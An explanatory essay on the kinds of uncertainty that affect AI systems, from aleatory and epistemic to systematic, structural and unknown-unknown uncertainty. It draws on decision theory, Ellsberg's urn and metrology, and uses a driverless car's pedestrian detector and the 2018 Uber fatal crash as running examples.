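# Systematic, structural and unknown-unknown uncertainty in AI systems, and why it resists measurement

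## Which kinds of uncertainty can be measured, and which cannot?

Uncertainty about an AI system is incomplete knowledge of what the system will do or of the world it will operate in. Engineers can measure part of this uncertainty by counting how often a component fails, or by running the same test many times and recording how much the score varies. It is harder to measure an instrument error that pushes every reading the same way, a mistake in the structure of the model used for a calculation, or an event that nobody has thought of. Physicists, statisticians, machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have all worked on these harder cases, mostly under different names.

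A pedestrian detector in a driverless car can illustrate all these kinds of uncertainty. It consists of a camera and a neural network, a program whose internal settings come from training on examples. Here the examples are street images in which people have marked the pedestrians. Suppose the developers test the detector on 10,000 new images, each showing a pedestrian, and it misses the pedestrian in 50. The miss rate is about 0.5%, and textbook statistics gives a margin of error of roughly 0.14 percentage points either way. This is risk in the narrow sense, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from uncertainty in 1921. With risk, people know the possible outcomes and know, or can reliably estimate, their probabilities.

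### Chance and lack of knowledge

Some of the misses look like pure chance. The network finds the pedestrian in one frame and misses her in another taken a fraction of a second apart, though the two differ only in a little sensor noise. Aleatory uncertainty ("aleatoric" in machine-learning papers) is randomness in the outcome that more data would not remove, given the chosen model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. If the training images include very few people in wheelchairs, the developers know little about how the detector performs on them, and a few thousand more images of them would help.

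In practice, aleatory and epistemic uncertainty occur together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) classes both a pedestrian suddenly appearing in the lane and a brake failure as aleatory, because collecting data makes neither event less likely. Data does, however, improve the estimate of how often such events happen. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) treats this mixture as normal in engineering. Li and colleagues describe wind as random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so their knowledge of that randomness is imperfect.

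A standard formula, the law of total variance, separates the two. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, apply it to a prediction averaged over several candidate models:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' average predictions

The first term is aleatory and the second epistemic. Suppose the developers train ten networks for the same task and give each one the same image of a blurred shape at the kerb. If every network gives a 50% chance that the shape is a person, the variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatory, because the image is ambiguous whichever network processes it. If five networks give 0% and five give 100%, the average is still 50% and the variance still 0.25, but all of it is epistemic. Both terms are calculated only from the candidate models, so neither includes a mistake that all ten share.

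Where the line falls also depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues note that a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic information about the die, and random only in a coarser description that omits it. (They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which standard theory treats as irreducibly random.) In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) turn this into a working rule for engineers that an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. So if the noise in the camera turns out to vary with the temperature of its chip, a developer who starts recording the temperature moves part of the uncertainty from aleatory to epistemic without changing the camera.

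### Errors that more data leaves in place

Now suppose a mechanic has mounted the camera half a degree off its correct angle. In every image, a pedestrian 40 metres ahead appears about 35 centimetres to one side of her true position. This is a systematic error, which shifts all measurements or outputs in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Using four times as many images halves the margin from random noise but leaves the 35-centimetre shift unchanged. Haußmann and colleagues define systematic uncertainty as uncertainty that persists even with infinite data unless somebody corrects the assumption behind it.

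Structural uncertainty concerns the form of the model, including whether it contains the right variables, causes and relations. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a review of large-scale energy modelling, locates it in choices such as where the analysis stops, which simplifications to use and how the components affect one another. In the driverless car, the software that predicts where a detected person will walk might rest on the assumption that people cross at crosswalks. It could then mispredict a jaywalker's path even if its developers had estimated every parameter precisely.

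In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. According to Insurance Journal's *Uber’s Self-Driving Car That Killed Pedestrian Lacked Tech to Detect Jaywalkers* (2019), the radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and never predicted that her path would cross the car's lane. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to the investigators' documents, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

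The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) makes the more ordinary explanations less likely. Its investigators found no defect in any major mechanical system that could have affected the car's performance, and technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash. A human operator was on board to take over but did not do so in time, so the gap in the software was one of several causes. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath. Four signs there already forbade pedestrians to cross, so someone had evidently thought of people crossing at that spot, but the possibility was missing from the software's model.

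### Unknown unknowns

An unknown unknown is a relevant possibility that nobody involved has thought of. For the pedestrian detector, it would be an object on the road that no developer, tester or regulator had imagined. Nobody involved can give a specific example, because naming the object requires thinking of it.

Some engineers call this ontological uncertainty. The term is central to the classification in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020), by two researchers at the car-parts maker Bosch. The paper explains the term with a toy universe that holds only two planets, each an ideal point mass. One observer models this universe with Newton's laws and can calculate every later position exactly from the starting positions and velocities. A second observer ignores the laws, repeatedly records where the planets are, and compiles the probability of finding a planet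 in each region of space. The first model is deterministic and the second is probabilistic, but both are legitimate descriptions of the same universe.

For the second observer, a planet's position at a given instant is a matter of chance even if all the probabilities are exactly right, and this uncertainty is aleatory. The second observer also has epistemic uncertainty, because the probabilities are estimated from a finite number of observations, and it shrinks with each new sighting. The Newtonian observer has epistemic uncertainty too if the planets are really lumpy bodies with uneven surfaces. Newton's laws still hold, but the point-mass calculation is slightly off, and information about how the mass is distributed would improve it.

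Later, the planets move in a way that contradicts both models, because a third planet is pulling on them. Neither model has a parameter for it, so better estimates of the two known masses do not help. Both observers have to rebuild their models to include a planet they had never considered.

Gansch and Adee apply the scheme to a camera whose classifier has only two classes, cars and pedestrians. They add a third category, "unknown object", to their analysis of what the camera will encounter, and assign 60% to cars, 30% to pedestrians and 10% to unknown objects. The numbers are illustrative. Engineers could estimate the 10% by searching old footage for objects that are neither cars nor pedestrians, but any object they found would no longer be unknown, and they could not use the footage to count objects that never appear in it. This is also why Gansch and Adee want to keep the categories separate.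 Further observation of the existing classifier reduces epistemic uncertainty, but ontological uncertainty requires a new study of the road environment and an extended model.

The phrase "unknown unknowns" dates back to at least 1950, when a writer on sociological research used it. By the late 1960s it was so common in American defence procurement that the industry had shortened it to "unk-unks". In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of new weapons systems into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, using the terms much as engineers do today. The phrase is now widely associated with Donald Rumsfeld, who used it as US Secretary of Defense at a press briefing on February 12, 2002, when asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq had supplied terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction.

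### How the kinds run together

The boundaries between these kinds of uncertainty are not sharp, and Gansch and Adee acknowledge this for epistemic and ontological uncertainty. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness, and that the degree of surprise at a new observation helps to tell them apart. Researchers who build object detectors divide them differently. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) classes uncertainty about an object absent from the training data as epistemic, and expects a detector to show high uncertainty when it encounters one. The disagreement matters in practice, because on this second view the detector's own output should give a warning. Gansch and Adee doubt that safeguards built into the system can help much in such cases, since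 designers can only build in what they know.

A known unknown can also become an unknown one when researchers misjudge the size of an error they know about. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, describe how this happens in physics, where every analysis involves deliberate approximations. An approximation does no harm if physicists judge the size of its error correctly, because they can widen the error bars to account for it. But astronomers, for instance, often estimate the distances of galaxies from their colours, and calibrate the method on a smaller sample with precisely measured distances. If bright, nearby galaxies are over-represented in that sample, the calibration introduces a bias that may go unnoticed. The astronomers then know that their distances are approximate, but not that they have misjudged the error.

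The same could happen with the miscalibrated camera. Suppose the developers know that camera mountings shift with use, measure the shift on a few cars in a cool workshop, and allow for a fifth of a degree. But on a hot road, the bracket bends by half a degree. The developers had already listed camera shift as an uncertainty and estimated its size, which may well have discouraged anyone from checking it again.

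### The same problem under different names

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues regard "systematics" in physics, "model misspecification" in statistics and "distribution shift" in machine learning as overlapping descriptions of one underlying problem. The terms differ somewhat in meaning, and misspecification and distribution shift can each occur without the other. Misspecification means that the true process lies outside the hypothesis space, the set of explanations or models that a method can consider. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use, as when a detector trained in sunny California is driven in a Norwegian winter.

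Physicists may find the machine-learning terms reversed. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a chapter written for particle physicists, traces the confusion to authors who equate aleatoric with statistical uncertainty and epistemic with systematic. As an experiment collects data, its statistical uncertainty falls and its systematic uncertainty does not, whereas in machine-learning texts aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible and epistemic uncertainty can shrink. The terms seem reversed because physicists have in mind more data from the same apparatus, while risk analysts have in mind new kinds of data that would improve the model. Physicists also usually use "model" to mean the physical theory and the simulated detector, while machine-learning researchers use it to mean the trained network. A low reported "model uncertainty" may therefore reflect only how well the network's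 parameters are known, and not how well the physical world is understood.

Haußmann and colleagues propose treating statistical versus systematic and aleatory versus epistemic as separate axes. The first describes the source of an uncertainty and the second describes its nature, so a systematic uncertainty can be either epistemic or aleatory. In their scheme, a wrong modelling assumption is systematic and epistemic. They class intrinsic detector noise as systematic and aleatory because it too remains however much data is collected, though this would surprise many engineers.

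Machine-learning researchers do not agree on what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean either. *Position* (2025), a critique of how the field uses the two terms, describes three incompatible readings of epistemic uncertainty: disagreement among the candidate models, the size of the set of models still possible, and the amount of training data near the case in question. For the same example, the first reading gives maximal uncertainty, the second minimal, and the third "it depends". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the problem to researchers using only two terms for the many concepts they need.

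### Probabilities come from inside a model

Settling on better terms would not remove the difficulty of measuring structural uncertainty and unknown unknowns. Anyone who computes a probability does so inside a model, and these two kinds of uncertainty concern the model itself. *Don't know, can't know* (2011), by David Spiegelhalter and Hauke Riesch, uses this distinction in a five-level scale of uncertainty. Three levels lie within the modelling and cover uncertainty about events, about parameters and about which model to use. The other two lie outside it and cover inadequacies that the analysts acknowledge and inadequacies they are unaware of.

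Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what this does to a calculated risk. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report gives the probability of X on the condition that A is true. The reader wants the probability of X, full stop, and the two are related by

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the probability of the catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who finds the argument very solid might still allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, which brings the total risk to about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, which the report did not calculate. One in a thousand is a modest allowance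 for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

When a calculated risk is already close to zero, as it usually is in claims about fatal failures in cars, aircraft or reactors, a flaw in the analysis probably means the true risk is higher, because nearly every other possible value is higher. For a mid-range probability, a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower, and the correction hardly matters. The detector's miss rate of 0.5%, for example, barely changes if there is one chance in a thousand that something was wrong with the test.

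The reader's two figures of one in a thousand are guesses, and Ord and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain accurate values for them in practice. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that every argument has failed, but cannot eliminate it, because no argument can fully account for its own chance of being wrong. That would take another argument, which could also be flawed.

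## Does every uncertainty have a probability?

A careful reader might put the chance of a flaw in a safety report at one in a thousand, but they have no count of similar reports to base that figure on. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether such a figure is a probability. Some hold that certain uncertainties have no numerical probability. Others hold that anyone who has to act has a probability for everything relevant to the decision, because their choices reveal it.

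### Cases that form a group and cases that do not

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, divided probability judgments into three kinds. A priori probabilities come from calculation, as when a mathematician works out the chance of a six on a perfect die without throwing it. Statistical probabilities come from counting. An insurer can't calculate from principles what share of a town's houses will burn next year, but can get a fair idea from records of past fires. The pedestrian detector's miss rate of 0.5% is also a statistical probability. Knight called the third kind estimates, and wrote that they have "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

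A business can remove most of its uncertainty by counting how often losses occur. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but if about the same proportion bursts every year, the loss is a fixed cost that can be included in the price. Fire insurance gives people who own only one house a similar fixed cost by pooling the risk across thousands of houses.

Knight's example of an estimate is a manufacturer considering a large extension to the factory. The manufacturer can measure some of the factors, but the decision as a whole is so unusual that there are too few similar ones to count. Because any two things resemble each other in some respect, a statistician could always compile the success rate of all factory extensions, but Knight doubted that anyone would act on it. A company about to launch driverless taxis in a new city has the same difficulty. It could count every company's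 launches, but their software and streets vary too much, or it could count only its own two earlier launches, which are too few.

Knight saw every gradation between a uniform group and a unique case. He pointed out that even unique decisions can form a group if the same person makes them. If a manager has usually been right, others have some reason to trust the manager's next judgment, however novel the problem. In the chapter that names the two categories "risk" and "uncertainty", Knight also conceded that the difference between them does not affect how a person should act in a single isolated case. People turn their confidence into a fraction and treat it like any other odds.

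John Maynard Keynes, also writing in 1921, drew the limit differently, arguing that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion and that only some of these relations have a numerical value. He discussed an English court case about a woman who had lost her chance in a beauty contest because the organiser breached a contract. Fifty contestants were competing for 12 prizes, and one appeal judge put the average chance at about one in four. But the organiser's personal taste would have decided the result. The woman had come first in her district, which gave her a better chance than contestants who had not, but Keynes saw no way to tell how much better.

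In his view, some probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more nor less likely than no rain, nor equally likely, and whether to take an umbrella is then an arbitrary choice.

### Measuring belief by choices

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, was unconvinced. In 1922 he compared Keynes to a surveyor who assigns a mountain a non-numerical height because mist keeps him from seeing whether it is taller than the others.

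Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and Probability*, proposed to measure a belief by how far a person would act on it. A walker at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who could confirm it. The more confident the walker is, the shorter the detour worth making to ask. Suppose the wrong road would cost 60 minutes, and the walker would spend at most 15 minutes on asking. If p is the walker's degree of belief in the chosen road, the two expected costs are equal at that limit:

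(1 − p) × 60 minutes = 15 minutes

so p is 0.75. Ramsey thought bets worked in the same way, and that people are in a sense betting all their lives, for instance on the train running whenever they go to the station. He accepted that some beliefs are harder to measure than others and that the result depends partly on the method. But he could not see how to divide beliefs sharply into those with a place on the numerical scale and those without one.

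The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory, in which a person's degree of belief is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage worked out the fullest version. He set out seven postulates about preferences between actions with uncertain results, and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if they had one definite probability for each event and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the results weighted by those probabilities. (The proof takes the list of possible results as given, so it does not cover results missing from the list.) If Savage is right, Knight's manufacturer does have a probability of success, and could find it by asking which bets on the extension they would accept.

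Ramsey argued that these degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, because otherwise a clever opponent could exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes both a statement and its denial to degree 0.51. This person would pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $1.02 and pay exactly $1, so the buyer loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

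Probabilities that are too low also lead to a sure loss. An engineer who knows little about a system might cautiously give 0.4 to "it will pass the review" and 0.4 to "it will fail". At those prices she would sell both tickets for a total of 80 cents and have to pay out a dollar on one of them, losing 20 cents whatever the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through each rule of probability in this way. If a person's prices break any of the rules, an opponent can construct a Dutch book against them. If the prices obey all the rules, no Dutch book of this kind is possible.

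The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed that the argument can also be reversed. A generous opponent could buy both 51-cent tickets from the person instead of selling them, guaranteeing the person a two-cent gain. Hájek called this a "Czech book" and showed that the original argument still holds if people accept any bet that is fair or favourable to them.

A more serious difficulty, at least for Knight's question, is that people can decline to bet. The argument requires a single price at which the engineer would both buy and sell. Suppose she would buy the "pass" ticket for at most 20 cents, sell it for at least 70, and refuse any price in between. For the "fail" ticket, her limits are 30 and 80 cents. Buying both tickets costs her at most 50 cents, and selling both brings in at least $1.50. No opponent can make a Dutch book against her, even though no single number describes her belief.

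### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, looked for situations in which thoughtful people would violate Savage's postulates and stand by their choices. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that the choices many reasonable people make in such situations do not reveal any meaningful probabilities. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

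| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly choose A and then D. The chance of winning is known to be one in three for A and two in three for D. For B it could be anything from zero to two in three, and for C anything from one in three to certainty.

Suppose the person has a probability for each colour, written r, b and y. All four bets pay either $100 or nothing, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the bet with the higher chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. Choosing A over B means that r is greater than b. Choosing D over C means that b + y is greater than r + y. The y cancels, leaving b greater than r, so no probabilities can fit both choices.

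Savage's sure-thing principle explains the cancelling. If two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. When the ball is yellow, A and B both pay nothing and C and D both pay $100, so yellow should not affect either choice. A person who picks A should therefore also pick C.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) summarises, think that people err by carrying over a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet usually has an advantage. People may suspect that there are few black balls when the bet is on black, and few yellow ones when it is on red or yellow. Such suspicion is sensible with a street hustler, but a mistake with an urn whose contents are fixed. Some experiments have also found the pattern rarer than theorists usually assume, and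 it seems to fade when people judge the uncertain bet without a clearer one to compare it with.

Ellsberg concluded that the theory is too strict. Savage had offered his postulates as maxims that a reasonable person would want to follow after thinking about them. Ellsberg applied that test and found people who still preferred A and D on reflection. He described their behaviour as "deliberate and orderly".

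The experiments measure how often people choose A and D, so they do not settle which reading is right, because that dispute is about what is reasonable. They do matter for the claim that choices reveal a probability for any event, because that claim fails for everyone who chooses A and D, whether or not those choices are mistakes.

### Several probabilities at once

Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of probability functions instead of one. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. For Ellsberg's urn, every member assigns red a probability of one third. The probabilities they assign to black range from zero to two thirds, and each member assigns the remainder to yellow. Using a set also distinguishes indecision from indifference. A person who is indifferent between two bets will prefer whichever one has a dollar added to its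 prize, whereas an undecided person may stay undecided.

The best-known objection is dilation, in which learning something makes a precise opinion vague. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it, and nobody has any idea whether a certain chip is faulty, so the committee members' probabilities for a fault range from 0 to 1. A technician who has seen both announces "same" if the coin shows heads and the chip is faulty, or if it shows tails and the chip is sound, and "different" otherwise. A member who gave the fault probability q now gives heads probability q after "same" and 1 − q after "different". Whichever she announces, the committee's probabilities for heads spread from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1, and everyone could have predicted this before she spoke.

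Defenders can reply that the announcement links the coin to the chip, so ignorance about the chip should carry over to the coin. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two other responses: changing the rule for updating the set, and excluding the sets that dilate.

A committee that includes every possible opinion also cannot learn. If some members are almost certain that a system fails half the time, a thousand flawless runs will leave them nearly as certain as before. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that this "belief inertia" does not arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Leaving out the most stubborn members restores learning, but somebody has to decide which ones to leave out, and the evidence may not help with that.

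A committee that disagrees still needs a rule for choosing. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. For each option, the decision maker finds the lowest expected value that any member calculates, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. In the urn example, the lowest values are about $33 for A, $0 for B, $33 for C and $67 for D (treating dollars as utility), so under this rule the decision maker picks A over B and D over C.

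The rule is also very pessimistic. Someone who followed it would not pay even $1 for bet B, although as many as 60 of the 90 balls might be black. In 1956 Ellsberg had complained about a related rule, minimax, which he thought suited only a "reluctant duelist" who has to fight and wants to lose as little as possible. The economist Leonid Hurwicz's remedy is to give the most favourable opinion some weight too. With a weight of one quarter on the highest value and three quarters on the lowest, B is worth about $17 and C $50, and the modified rule still recommends A and D. But the weight reflects the decision maker's temperament, and no observation of the urn could show that it is correct.

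Info-gap decision theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, does not use probabilities. The decision maker starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. Suppose developers estimate that their detector will miss 0.5% of pedestrians at night. A slow shuttle would be acceptably safe with a miss rate of up to 3%, and a faster one with a rate of up to 1%. The slow design tolerates an error of 2.5 percentage points in the estimate and the fast one only half a point, so info-gap analysis favours the slow design. Engineers often reason in a similar way when they add a safety margin.

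Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the theory, objects that the method searches outwards from an estimate that is likely to be substantially wrong under severe uncertainty. If the true miss rate at night is 20%, neither shuttle is safe, and the comparison between 2.5 points and half a point is irrelevant. Supporters answer that the estimate is the best one available, and that knowing how much error a plan can tolerate is useful. This seems a good answer only when engineers have some reason to think the estimate is roughly right.

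Statisticians in Savage's tradition object to all such rules. They cite theorems showing that, under certain mathematical conditions, any decision rule worth using is also the best rule for someone with a suitable probability distribution, so the alternatives appear unnecessary. But these theorems establish only that such a distribution exists, and the decision maker may have no reason to believe it.

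### Stating a number and supporting it

To say that every uncertainty has a probability is to claim both that a person can always state a number for it and that something supports that number.

Knight and Ramsey largely agree on the first. Knight accepted that people estimate how likely their own judgments are to be correct, and that such an estimate, like a probability, is a fraction between zero and one. He denied only that it measures anything objective. Ramsey held that the rules of probability separate consistent sets of beliefs from inconsistent ones, but he did not claim that they single out one rational degree of belief. If one engineer gives a new system a 1% chance of a serious failure and another gives it a 99% chance, both are safe from a Dutch book as long as the first gives a 99% chance of no serious failure and the second gives 1%.

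Ellsberg's urn shows that two equal probabilities can have very different support. Suppose a person gives both red and black a probability of one third, then draws a black ball and puts it back. The probability of red on the next draw is still one third, because the number of red balls is known. The probability of black should rise by an amount that depends on how the person thinks the urn was filled. Someone who thought every number of black balls from 0 to 60 was equally likely would raise it to about 45%. Someone who imagined a fair coin toss for each of the 60 balls would raise it only to about 34%. Both people started from one third and followed the rules of probability, and the description of the urn doesn't favour either assumption.

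Defenders of single probabilities can correctly point out that each of these people did express the difference between red and black, through a distribution over the possible contents of the urn. This weakens the case for imprecise probability as a description of what people believe. But the choice of distribution still needs support, and counting draws cannot provide it until many more have been made.

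So someone who has to choose can always come up with a number, and in a one-off decision it may do no harm. Problems start when people pass the number on without saying where it came from. For example, a safety report might add a brake failure rate, based on ten million recorded stops, to a panel's guess at the chance of a design error in the software. The sum looks like a single measurement, but if the guess is the larger of the two, the sum is hardly better supported than the guess. Knight's idea of grouping judgments by person offers a partial check, since a panel with a good record on similar questions deserves more trust than one with no record. But for a new kind of system, there may be no similar questions with known answers to judge the panel by.

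### "Severe uncertainty" in AI risk

Philosophers of technology have recently returned to Knight's distinction under the name of severe uncertainty. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in *Introduction*, use the term for situations in which at least one of these is unknown or unclear: the right model of how the variables are related, the probabilities of the relevant quantities, the right theory of rational choice, or the ethical issues that the uncertainty raises. This category is broader than Knight's and includes structural uncertainty. They also quote Keynes, who later wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead.

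In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati apply the idea to AI, starting from a scheme disaster planners use that divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, the exposure is the people and buildings in the area, and the vulnerability depends on things like building standards and evacuation plans. Planners can estimate all three with some confidence in a region they have surveyed.

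General-purpose AI systems, which can perform many tasks they were not specifically designed or trained for, make each part harder to estimate. Developers cannot list every use in advance, so they cannot list every malfunction or misuse either. Anyone with an internet connection may start using the system for something new, so developers do not know who will be exposed or how vulnerable those people will be. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of people who get round a model's safeguards to write malware. Anyone who knows that the model can write code can foresee this misuse, but it is unclear how to assign it a probability before the model is widely used.

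This difficulty makes it harder to apply the definition of risk in the European Union's AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The Act avoids much of the calculation by listing types of use that count as high-risk, such as safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water and electricity. This approach works less well for a system whose uses are open-ended.

Ramsey would presumably have answered that a developer who releases the model has already bet that the harm from malware will be tolerable, and so has a probability for that outcome even if no one writes it down. But the developer's willingness to release the model is no evidence that the probability is right. After release, the developer can count attempts at misuse, and part of the uncertainty becomes statistical in Knight's sense. But the count covers only one model with one set of safeguards.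 When the developer releases a more capable successor, it has to judge again how closely the old cases resemble the new ones.

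## Why does repeating a measurement not reveal a systematic error?

Using more images did not correct the misaligned camera's 35-centimetre shift, and a short calculation shows how misleading the extra data can be. Suppose engineers use a distance sensor on the driverless car to find out how far away a parked van is. The readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The sensor also reads 2 centimetres too long every time, and nobody knows this. Each reading is then

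reading = true distance + b + e

where b is the bias of 2 centimetres and e is noise, which differs from one reading to the next and averages zero in the long run.

If the engineers average n readings, the error of the average is b plus the average of the n noise terms. Some of these terms are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the variance of their average is the variance of a single reading, σ², divided by n. The bias has the same sign every time, so none of it cancels. Squaring the error and taking the expected value gives

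expected squared error = σ²/n + b²

The cross term, 2b times the average noise, drops out because the noise has mean zero. Only σ²/n shrinks as the engineers take more readings. They don't know about the bias, so they report the usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 times σ/√n.

| Readings | Expected squared error (cm²) | Reported interval | Chance that the interval contains the true distance |
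| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 4 + 4 = 8 | ± 3.9 cm | 83% |
| 100 | 1 + 4 = 5 | ± 2.0 cm | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 + 4 = 4.01 | ± 0.2 cm | almost 0% |

More data reduces the expected squared error from 8 to about 4, but the reported interval shrinks much faster than the error. With 10,000 readings, the engineers report the distance to within 2 millimetres, although their estimate is off by 2 centimetres.

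The engineers could not detect the bias from the readings alone. They estimate the noise from how far each reading lies from the average, and the bias shifts both by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes it. A sensor that reads 2 centimetres too long produces the same scatter as a perfectly adjusted one. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system's test score if the answer key is wrong in a consistent direction.

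### What an error bar includes

Metrologists, who study measurement, have an agreed way of allowing for biases they suspect. The standard reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), issued by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of international standards and science organisations. The guide distinguishes two ways of estimating uncertainty. A Type A evaluation analyses a series of observations statistically, as the engineers did when they calculated the 10-centimetre scatter. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments.

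Suppose the sensor's data sheet gives a possible offset of up to 3 centimetres either way. If the engineers treat every value in that range as equally likely, the offset has a standard deviation of 3/√3, or about 1.7 centimetres. They add its variance to the variance of the average. With 10,000 readings, the combined standard deviation is still about 1.7 centimetres. Metrologists commonly double this figure, which gives an interval of about ±3.5 centimetres around the average. This interval contains the true distance, and more readings will hardly narrow it.

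Type A and Type B are methods of evaluating uncertainty, and do not correspond to random and systematic error. A random error can become systematic when somebody reuses a result. If a technician calibrates a sensor once, the random noise in that calibration becomes a fixed offset in every later measurement that relies on it.

A Type B evaluation can cover only effects that somebody has thought of. JCGM notes that an unrecognised systematic effect adds to the error of a result but cannot be part of its stated uncertainty. The stated uncertainty also excludes blunders in recording or analysing data. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a more recent introduction to the same guidance, says that one challenge of modelling a measurement is identifying all the relevant quantities. It refers readers to the 2008 text's list of ten common sources of uncertainty, but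 that list is useful mainly for effects that metrologists have met before.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, divides systematic effects into three overlapping classes, which Cruz-Martinez and colleagues report under the nicknames "good", "bad" and "ugly". Researchers can evaluate good effects with additional data, as when the engineers measure the sensor's offset against a surveyed distance. Bad effects come from gaps in knowledge about the measurement itself, such as the reading error of an instrument or a correction taken from an imperfect simulation. Ugly effects concern the theory needed to interpret a measurement. For example, one method of finding the proton's radius requires more than 20 theoretical corrections, and an error in any of them would make the radius wrong even if the measurement were perfect. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the bad or ugly effects.

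### How often error bars turn out too small

If scientists' error bars covered every important effect, independent measurements of the same quantity would rarely differ by much more than those error bars. Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto, tested this on about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times with stated uncertainties. The medical results came from Cochrane reviews, which pool clinical trials, and the physics results came from standard reference collections. The largest group came from interlaboratory comparisons, in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or a contaminated food sample, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results.

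Bailey compared the measurements of each quantity in all possible pairs. For each pair he calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two values and u₁ and u₂ their standard uncertainties, meaning uncertainties expressed as standard deviations. If one laboratory reports 10.0 ± 0.3 and another 12.0 ± 0.4, the difference is 2.0, the combined uncertainty is 0.5 and z is 4. He weighted the pairs so that a quantity with hundreds of measurements would not swamp the rest. If the uncertainties were accurate and the errors followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, z would exceed 5 in about 6 of every 10 million pairs.

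| Field | Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 14,097 | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Expected from a bell curve | | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically 0% |

The excess is moderate at z = 2, but at z = 5 the interlaboratory figure is about 200,000 times the expected one. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The best fit came from the Student's t family of curves, in which the chance of a very large disagreement falls as a power of its size. In particle physics, a disagreement of z = 10 is about six times rarer than one of z = 5. On a bell curve, it would be more than ten million billion times rarer.

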